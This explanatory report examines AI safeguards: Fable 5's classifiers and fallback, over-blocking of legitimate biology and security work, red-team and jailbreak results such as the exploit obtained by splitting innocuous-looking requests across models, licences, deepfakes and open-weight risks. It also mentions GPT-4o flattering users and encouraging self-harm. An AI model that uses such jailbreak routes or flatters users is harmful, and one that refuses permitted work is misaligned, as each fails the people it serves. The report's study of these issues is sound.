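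The programmer's request may be harmless and still fall within what Anthropic calls the safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) divides security requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones. Searching for flaws was ambiguous, since attackers and defenders both do it, while building a chain of exploits was clearly harmful. At launch the classifiers blocked ambiguous and harmful requests, plus a band of probably benign ones, which is the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin helps catch harmful requests that look safer than they are.

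It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the filter may reach only tasks that were harmless anyway. Amazon researchers got slightly past the filter in June, when they had Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model until 1 July. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

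Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. This may have been necessary to restore the government's confidence. But if weaker models can do the same thing, the classifier prevents very little additional harm and makes the model less useful to ordinary programmers.

What follows a flag depends on the subject. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 handled all the fallbacks. Anthropic's current help page, which covers Fable 5.2, gives these rules:

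| Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive security work, such as building exploits or malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Much dual-use biology and chemistry, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| Some specialised work on developing frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers |

The blocks in the last two rows have less to do with preventing attacks on the public. Anthropic argues that rivals could use Fable's answers to train models of similar ability and release them without safeguards. This is a real concern, but these blocks also protect Anthropic from competition, so outsiders have reason to examine them more sceptically than a block on malware. The company initially hid its safeguard on AI research from users, then apologised in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and made the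 safeguard visible.

In Anthropic's apps, the programmer sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the programmer switches back. After that, Fable's classifiers will reread the flagged message and may flag it again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation instead.

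Businesses that build on the API have to set up fallback themselves. If they don't, a flagged request returns only a code for why the model stopped, and their customers may get no answer. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, including those flagged for biology. It says this disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges. Still, it is unfair to charge honest users for requests blocked by mistake.

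### OpenAI's layered checks

OpenAI uses similar layers on GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a fast classifier scans every conversation for information related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. On Sol and Terra, the two more capable versions, another classifier monitors the model's activations as it generates an answer. If this classifier detects a problem, it pauses the answer and passes it to a separate reasoning model, which releases or withholds it.

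Both companies thus use their slower, more careful check only on traffic that a quicker one has flagged. But as the article describes it, the GPT-5.6 process withholds an answer that fails the check, whereas Fable usually passes the request to another model. OpenAI's pause at least gives a harmless answer another chance to pass before it is withheld.

When a user behaves suspiciously, OpenAI may also run an automated review of their other conversations, which helps it notice projects split over many requests. This can lead to a manual review, and finally to a suspension or ban.

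Even Luna, the cheapest version, has the fast classifier. According to the article, developers of high-volume services may now run into refusals and account reviews on a low-cost model, and the pauses can slow answers on the larger versions. OpenAI's later and more capable model, Astra, also has standard safeguards.

### Why most flags are wrong

A filter can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it flags a session. Suppose a million sessions include 100 harmful ones, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful sessions and flags 5% of the harmless ones (these numbers are invented). It stops 99 harmful sessions but also flags 49,995 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 500 is correct.

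The table shows how this changes with the filter, still with 100 harmful sessions in a million.

| Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions stopped | Misfires | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 1 in 506 |
| 99% | 0.75% | 99 | 7,499 | 1 in 77 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |

Even if a filter flags just one in a thousand harmless sessions, ten of every eleven sessions it flags are harmless. A flag is therefore weak evidence against the user. In the case shown in the first row, a provider that closed accounts after one flag would remove about 500 honest users for each malicious one.

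This arithmetic is also the reason for a second check. Suppose a careful reviewing model examines the 50,094 sessions that the first filter flagged, clears nine tenths of the harmless ones and wrongly clears one harmful one. The system now stops 98 harmful sessions and about 5,000 harmless ones, so one in 52 of the sessions it stops is harmful. The reviewing model reads only a twentieth of the traffic, so it can be slower and better than the first filter.

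The filter flags long sessions more often than short ones. If each harmless request has a 0.5% chance of being flagged, and the chances are independent, a session of ten requests has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. For an agent that makes 100 requests while it rebuilds a program, the chance is 39%. Programmers who leave a model to work for hours will therefore see far more interruptions than an average over all sessions suggests.

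### Why fallback is cheaper than refusal

Suppose an answer from the best model is worth 10 units to a user, and an answer from the weaker model is worth 8. An honest user loses 10 units if the system refuses, and 2 if it falls back to the weaker model. Over the 49,995 misfires in the example, users would lose about 500,000 units with refusals and about 100,000 with fallback. With fallback, the developer can therefore use a wider safety margin for the same loss to users.

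*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), also from DeepLearning.AI, reports how Fable 5 scored when Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers had blocked, the combined score was 93.18%, in second place. When Vals counted each block as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. Users would hardly notice a problem on this test if they had the fallback to Opus, but would find the model useless for much of science without it.

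Fallback works less well for long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. When its safeguards diverted a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The diverted tasks covered different subjects and may have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gap. But Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% of tasks when it worked alone on the test, so users clearly lose some performance when it takes over.

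The safety case for fallback depends on what the weaker model can do. In tests of cybersecurity ability, Fable 5.1's classifiers fired so consistently that the model performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable adds no cyber ability beyond what Opus 4.8 already offers. This argument about added harm is sound as long as the classifiers fire on real attacks as reliably as they did in the tests.

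The weaker model also needs its own protection. paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in the attack tests Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. That model, Opus, has its own safety systems, so it may block the request too, and the user still gets a refusal. A developer without a capable and well-protected older model can't offer fallback.

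### How many harmless requests do the filters block?

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified flags, but if harmful sessions are as rare as in the example, nearly all the flags were mistakes or blocks on legitimate specialist work.

Users can have very different experiences even if safeguards fire in only 5% of sessions on average. If biologists and security specialists accounted for 3% of sessions, and the safeguards fired in all of those and in 2% of the rest, the overall rate would be 4.9%. Outside tests suggest that the blocks were heavily concentrated in this way. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, another evaluation company, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, and Agents' Last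 Exam reported that Fable refused about 35% of its tasks.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what to allow and block, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. Users could now ask Fable about their lab results or biology homework with far fewer interruptions.

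It is slightly unclear what the 85% refers to. The August announcement applies it to biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is narrower and fits better with the fact that research questions still fall back.

The September figure for cybersecurity also needs care, because part of the improvement comes from a change in the rules. Anthropic says its newest safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer requests, and that users of its programming tool Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. But Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, while Fable 5 was meant to block such searches. Fable 5.1 still may not search compiled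 programs, the machine-readable form that users receive. This distinction favours defenders, who usually have the source code of their own software, over attackers, who often don't. Users benefit from fewer interruptions either way, but a classifier can interrupt people less often because it has less to block, even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The classifier also seems to have improved. On a sample of purely defensive coding work, such as patching known flaws and responding to attacks, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5. It still blocked more than the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the stronger model.

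Nearly all of these false positives come from the classifiers rather than the model's own training. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its extra safeguards on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, it refused 0% of them through the API and 0.34% in the Claude app. Developers can therefore reduce false positives by retraining the small, separate classifiers, which is much quicker than retraining the model.

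The filters also measurably reduce performance on ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of the gap could be chance variation between runs, but this is the most direct published comparison of the same model with and without its filters.

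The same help page covers Fable 5.2, and Anthropic still tells users there to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and advises against using Fable for professional biology. The August and September percentages are improvements over Fable 5 at launch, so they aren't error rates for Fable 5.2.

### How much harm gets through?

These reductions in false positives are good news only if the filters still catch dangerous requests, since a filter that blocked nothing would have no false positives either. Missed requests are harder to measure because honest users complain when they are blocked, but criminals don't report the useful answers they get, and the provider may never learn of them. Most evidence about missed harm therefore comes from tests in which people or programs play the attacker.

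Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on Anthropic's own collection of harmful cybersecurity examples. This is reassuring about familiar requests, but a company that knows the test examples can keep improving its classifier until it passes, and attackers will try things that are not in the collection.

Anthropic therefore also hired outside testers, who looked for jailbreaks:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers obtained one with the help of a weaker model, after Fable had answered requests that each looked harmless.
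- 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract information for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. It got useful answers to two, both of them dual-use.

This testing found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme before Fable 5's release had also found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

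These are strong results, but professional testers work for days and a determined group can work for months. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and an attacker makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The provider has to notice the roughly 198 blocked attempts and stop the attacker, so account reviews matter as much as the filter's accuracy on a single request.

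OpenAI's Daybreak tests compared levels of access and did not measure resistance to jailbreaks, so they can't show whether OpenAI's filters are better than Anthropic's.

Classifiers for cybersecurity and biology also don't block other harms. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its extra safeguards on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, with no added instructions, 94.67% of its responses were harmless, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. The rest, about one in 19, gave some help with the harmful request. In the Claude app, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, the harmless share rose to 99.53%. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included practical details. Even so, a business that builds on the API without adding its own instructions starts with noticeably weaker protection than Anthropic's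 app has.

All of these figures come from tests. To estimate missed harm in real use, a provider could have experts review a random sample of unflagged conversations. But if 100 in a million were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain only one on average. Investigations of actual attacks are a better source, and providers could publish how often the attacker was found to have used an unflagged account.

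### The complaints of biologists

Biologists had the most reason to complain at launch, because Fable 5 sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, an ability that scientists outside the company couldn't use. Nine of the 14 protein targets in the company's study produced strong candidates.

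In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the safeguards overeager and not very precise. He also pointed out that nobody had to use Fable, since Opus 4.8 was still available on the same terms. Biologists had therefore lost nothing, though they were at a disadvantage compared with colleagues in other fields.

Anthropic replied that beneficial and dangerous biology can be hard to tell apart. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A malicious group could present its work as the same kind of research. Anthropic added that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access to the model by weeks or months.

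This is a good defence of a temporary restriction. A programmer in June gained a lot from the early release, and a biologist who fell back to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than the week before. It is a less convincing defence of a permanent one, because the August update helped patients, students and doctors but changed little for professional researchers.

The restriction also changes what Anthropic's error rates mean. The company counts a block as a false positive only if the content falls outside the area it means to protect. That area includes virology, so a block on an honest vaccine researcher counts as correct. The biology classifier can therefore have a very low official error rate while it turns away nearly every professional biologist. Retraining won't fix this, because a classifier given only the request can't distinguish the vaccine researcher from someone who asks the same question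 with worse intentions. Anthropic's remedy is therefore its verification programme for life scientists.

### Evaluators and the 30-day rule

Fable's design also made it hard for outsiders to measure the model. Mythos 5 was not publicly available, so evaluators had to test Fable 5 with its filters on. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had produced an answer.

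Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers and published a blended score, while Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with fallback and one that counted refusals as failures. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* argues that neither approach is fully satisfactory, because a score without the classifiers measures a model the public can't use, and a score with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers.

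Both scores are useful if evaluators label them clearly. A customer needs to know what the filtered product can do, and a government worried about theft or misuse needs to know what the model can do without filters. Anthropic partly met this need in September by publishing Mythos 5.1's Terminal-Bench score beside Fable 5.1's and explaining which models had completed the blocked tasks. Evaluators could also record the date of each test and the share of tasks that fell back to another model.

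ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic had begun to require that all traffic on Mythos-class models be stored for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions. Its caution was reasonable because a private test permanently loses its value if the questions leak, even by accident.

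Business customers had a related worry about confidential data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* observed that the 30-day period matched a White House framework under which companies voluntarily share frontier models with the government before release. Forrester saw safety monitoring and possible government visibility as related issues. That gives customers a reason to ask who can see their data, but it is not evidence that the government reads it.

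Anthropic answered that it needs the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find false positives. It promised to log every time a person looks at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without having their data retained until its system for monitoring data on customers' own infrastructure is ready. Under that system, customers will do any human review themselves by default.

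The exemption makes Fable usable for more businesses, and perhaps for some evaluators. But for now it also leaves Anthropic with less evidence to spot an attacker who makes 200 attempts from inside an exempt organisation. Anthropic reduces that risk by limiting the exemption to customers it has already checked, though it may not have intended the exemption for independent evaluators with private tests.

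## Do licences and usage terms change what people do?

Licences and usage terms can influence companies and other users who have something to lose, but they do little to stop people who are anonymous or don't mind breaking rules. Unlike a filter, which blocks a harmful request when somebody makes it, a written ban works only if people obey it or the developer can find out about a breach and respond.

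### What a developer can do after a breach

A licence on downloadable weights lets people copy and use them on certain conditions. On a hosted service, the usage policy is part of the contract that customers accept when they open an account. Either document can contain an acceptable-use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, distinguishes these binding policies from model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with their models. A model card may describe medical diagnosis as outside the model's intended use without forbidding it.

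A company that hosts its model can respond to a breach of its terms on the same day by limiting the customer's requests or closing the account. A developer that has published its weights usually learns of a breach from the victim or the press, and can then ask websites to take down copies, refuse further downloads or sue.

Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in April 2024 and found 127 distinct bans. Anthropic's policy had 69, while the one from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. The shorter policies are less permissive than they look, since all 30 also forbid illegal content.

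Developers that published their weights had more bans on average (24.5) than those that didn't (20). Klyman suggests one reason may be that developers give up little by adding bans they can't enforce. The number of bans is therefore a poor guide to how much control a developer has.

### How BLOOM's licence works

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed using licences to make ethical guidelines legally enforceable. These licences, called Responsible AI Licenses or RAIL, let people use, alter and share a model as long as they avoid certain uses. BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, created an early and influential one for its language model BLOOM by adapting the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and adding restrictions on use.

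The *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, whose full text is in ScanCode LicenseDB, has 13 bans. They cover illegal uses, harm to minors, harassment, impersonation, discrimination, and false information meant to hurt others. Some broader ones forbid users from providing medical advice, publishing generated text without saying that a machine wrote it, or producing information for use in policing or asylum decisions.

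The bans in BLOOM's licence are meant to apply to every later user of the model. Suppose a small company fine-tunes BLOOM to answer customers' questions and sells the result to shops. It must give each shop a copy of the licence, mark the files it changed, and write the bans into its own contract as enforceable terms. A shop that passes the model on has the same duties. The bans also cover models trained to imitate BLOOM's answers, and they still apply if the company offers BLOOM as a hosted service.

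The licence gives much less detail about what happens when someone ignores it. Permission to copy the model is subject to the licence's terms, so BigScience could argue that a user who breaks them has infringed its copyright or breached a contract. But the permission is "irrevocable", and no clause ends it automatically for misuse. BigScience also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this right has little practical value when the model runs on someone else's computer.

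Enforcement becomes harder each time a model is passed on. Klyman cites an argument that Responsible AI Licenses don't oblige a company to act against its own customers, and that the original developer can't sue those customers. If so, a ban could apply to the shops in the example with nobody both able and willing to enforce it there.

The bans can also affect harmless work. When yjernite invited comments for BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher replied that the rule on labelling machine-written text threatened his whole field of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship. A label would give the hidden message away. The ban on medical advice has no exception for tools that a doctor supervises, so a hospital that follows the rule would have to choose another model, though a less careful website could ignore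 it.

### Llama and the permissive licences

Meta's licence for Llama 2 also bans harmful uses, but it protects Meta's business too. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) notes that a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a further licence, a condition that affects only a few of Meta's largest rivals. Meta also prohibited people from using Llama 2's answers to improve other language models. It dropped this rule with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required developers to start a derived model's name with "Llama". Users must also cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim over how they used the model.

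Some of Meta's bans are very broad. Llama 2's policy forbids uses related to operating heavy machinery where there is a risk of injury. Klyman points out that this could plausibly cover a robotics company that uses the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot.

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT have no list of banned uses. They mainly require people to keep the copyright and licence notices.

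| | BLOOM's RAIL licence | Llama 2 licence | Apache 2.0 or MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful uses | 13 | Yes, in a separate policy | None |
| Limits on large companies | None | Further licence above 700 million monthly users | None |
| Training other models on the answers | Allowed, but the bans carry over to imitations | Only to improve Llama 2 and models derived from it | Allowed |
| Duty to pass on use restrictions | Yes | Yes | None to pass on |

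Several prominent developers have chosen permissive licences. Klyman's examples from 2024 include Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and xAI's Grok-1, both under Apache 2.0, and Microsoft's Phi-2 under MIT. In 2025, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0. Developers that want businesses to adopt their models have a good reason to use permissive licences, because a cautious legal department may recommend a model without restrictions over one with vague bans.

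### Many models carry the terms, but few applications do

Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues examined 174,163 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face and found that the share with a RAIL rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024. Much of this growth came from the image generator Stable Diffusion and models based on it. Anyone who publishes an altered version has to keep the licence's bans on certain uses, so many developers may have inherited the licence rather than chosen it. RAILs ranked second by number of repositories but only fourth by downloads.

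Programmers often drop a model's licence terms when they build it into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched software on GitHub for the names of about 9,000 popular models. They checked that each program ran the model, then compared the program's licence with the model's. The two conflicted in 128,568 of 362,424 cases, or 35.5%. In most of these, a program with a permissive licence used a model with AI-specific restrictions. Only 0.4% of programs that used such a model kept a licence of the same kind.

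Jewitt and colleagues compared licences, not uses, so their figures don't show how many programmers misuse models. Their count would include a harmless homework app with the wrong licence but not a harassment tool with the right one. The result also depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. When they applied the European Commission's licence-comparison rules to the same cases, the rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%. Those rules were written for ordinary software and miss AI-specific bans, so 3.2% is probably too low. But 35.5% may be too high, because a program that contains only a model's name can leave users to download the weights from the original page, with the original terms.

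The study shows that people who use an application will often see no sign of the restrictions on the model inside it. Programmers could have fixed 86% of the licence conflicts by choosing a different licence, which suggests that they were more often careless or confused than defiant.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced models on Hugging Face and the altered versions people made from them. It found that licences tended to become more permissive from one version to the next, even though some, such as the one for Google's Gemma, require people to pass on the original agreement. The paper concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

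### Deepfake models

Image generators provide better evidence about harmful behaviour. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using it to harass others, yet thousands of people have published versions that imitate a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the sharing site Civitai at the end of 2024, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

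The researchers also examined a smaller set of models in detail and found 2,081 that depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women. They found no sign that any of these people had consented. The 15 million downloads don't measure the number of victims or abusers, because not every such model is for sexual images and one person can download many. But the licence didn't keep these tools from becoming common.

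The websites had rules too. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai banned sexual images of real people on its pages, but didn't clearly ban models that could produce them, so many uploaders technically complied by choosing modest sample pictures.

| Stable Diffusion and Flux models examined | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,158 | 10,191 |
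| Depicting identifiable people | 197 | 1,884 |
| Share | 3.8% | 18.5% |

Hugging Face's clearer rule may explain part of this gap. The sites also attract different users, and the researchers selected models from each in slightly different ways, so the table can't show how large the rule's effect was.

Active enforcement seems to matter more than wording. Civitai strictly prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child sexual abuse material. Closing a few accounts could have removed many of the models of celebrities, since a single user had uploaded 975 of them.

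Civitai later banned all deepfakes of real people. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Civitai's announcement mostly cited legal requirements, and about 5,000 of the deepfake models reportedly moved to Hugging Face. That is roughly a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban probably made the models harder to find, but people who had already downloaded them could keep using and sharing them.

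A hosting site can also enforce a model's licence in ways the developer may not have intended, such as by using a broad ban on harming others to take down political satire. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying project, and it was unclear who had asked for the removal.

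### Would a court enforce the terms?

The main legal objection comes from Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. A software licence usually works because copying a program without permission infringes its owner's copyright, so the owner can allow copying on conditions and sue people who break them. Under US law, copyright protects human authorship and doesn't cover purely functional things. Weights are numbers that an automated process produces to make a model work, so they may not qualify. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people don't need the developer's permission to copy them, and the conditions lose most of their legal force.

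The developer could still claim that the user broke a contract, but Henderson and Lemley see two difficulties. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it may not cover someone who got the file from a friend. Some US courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law doesn't protect, because federal copyright law overrides state contract law. Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks are unlikely to help either.

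As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even though the deepfake models were a perfect test case. Meta stopped sending takedown notices over its leaked LLaMA model as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. San Francisco's city attorney relied on public law, not the models' licences, to sue websites that used open models to make fake sexual images. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should ban harmful uses directly instead of relying on companies' terms.

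Defenders of these licences can reply that a rule may work even if no one sues to enforce it. Klyman expects most companies to comply to avoid legal risk, and notes that most individuals don't want to generate banned content anyway. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute presents the licences as a way to help developers and users feel they share responsibility. McDuff and colleagues add that legislation is slow, so licences can fill the gap while a technology is new.

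Klyman's point about companies is convincing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company sees a 2% chance that a developer will sue it, a 30% chance that the court will then enforce the licence, and a loss of $20 million if it does. The expected cost is 0.02 × 0.3 × $20 million, or $120,000, which is enough to make the company read the licence or choose another model. For an anonymous person making fake nudes at home, the chance of a lawsuit is close to zero, so the expected cost would be tiny even if courts always enforced the licence.

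Licences would barely deter anonymous abusers even if they were clearly enforceable, so uncertain enforceability matters more for controlling companies, and a badly written ban mostly burdens the honest ones.

A law can strengthen a licence term by requiring it. California's AI Transparency Act obliges certain developers to put hidden labels in generated content and to require licensees to keep the labelling feature. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty comes from the statute, so it should depend less on whether anyone holds copyright in the weights. But the developer still has to find out about the breach, and an anonymous user can ignore the revocation.

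### Account bans

Hosted services can enforce their terms without going to court. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because its usage policy prohibited political campaigning and impersonation without consent.

Henderson and Lemley note that OpenAI has also found foreign adversaries using its models for disinformation and influence campaigns. OpenAI published a report on such campaigns in May 2024, and in August it said it had disrupted an Iranian one.

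Closing an account doesn't remove what a campaign has already published, and its operators can open new accounts or switch to a downloadable model. Still, a company that hosts its model has a chance to notice such a campaign, interrupt it and warn the public.

Outsiders can't easily judge how consistently companies enforce their policies. Klyman cites a 2024 review in which 10 of 14 developers disclosed some general information about enforcement, but only eight said whether users could appeal. Google reported that it had taken no action under its policy on banned uses of generative AI. This could mean that few people broke the rules, that Google didn't look, or that it acted under other policies.

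Enforcement can also discourage useful research. People who test a model's safeguards have to ask it for forbidden content, and another study that Klyman cites found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. While researchers were investigating whether image models could copy protected works, Midjourney threatened in its terms to "come find" users whose copyright infringement cost it money and collect from them. It removed the threat after the researchers complained. A simple exemption for good-faith testing would make the rules less harmful to researchers without helping propagandists.

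### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Usage terms can also fail when an important customer refuses to accept them. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from the court's opinion:

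- **January 2026:** Defence secretary Pete Hegseth, whose official title is now Secretary of War, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".
- **24 February:** He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk.
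- **6 March:** The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon's position has some logic, because an elected government is accountable for how it fights wars and has reason to object when a supplier sets limits stricter than the law. But allowing "any lawful use" removes the protection that the supplier's usage policy provides where the law is weak or out of date, which is where such a policy could do the most good. The Pentagon could have declined to buy Claude. Calling the company a security risk went further, because it also affected contractors that used the model in the Pentagon's systems.

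On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk.

Limits on military use remain legal under the ruling, and Anthropic can keep them in its contracts with other customers. But the ruling makes them harder to insist on. Other companies may find it easier to change their terms, as OpenAI reportedly did in January 2024 when it deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy.

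On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also objected that it had not received the legally required notice and chance to respond. It cited a conflicting ruling by a federal court in California on a parallel designation.

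The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

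## What protection remains when the weights can be downloaded?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the only protections left are those the developer built in and those that other companies add when they host or adapt the model. Neither kind is very strong yet. The most promising measure is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This makes a model much harder to misuse in some fields, but it doesn't stop users from supplying the missing information.

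*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models to show that a developer who releases a model's weights gives up the ability to roll it back for everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, OpenAI could only publish a corrected version and hope that people installed it.

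Users can also switch off a published safety classifier or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Most people don't have the skill to retrain a large model themselves. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that one professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. A safeguard that most skilled teams can't remove therefore protects the public only until one team removes it and shares its version.

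### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model can't reveal facts it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text without documents about dual-use biology. They then tested the models with questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats.

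The filter had two stages. The first searched for keywords and passed any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 91% of the total. A small classifier then checked the remaining documents and removed those it flagged as being about the dangerous topics. This took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more keywords. These made up about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and inevitably included a lot of harmless biology.

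The researchers also had to prevent the models from passing the test by guesswork. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to decline.

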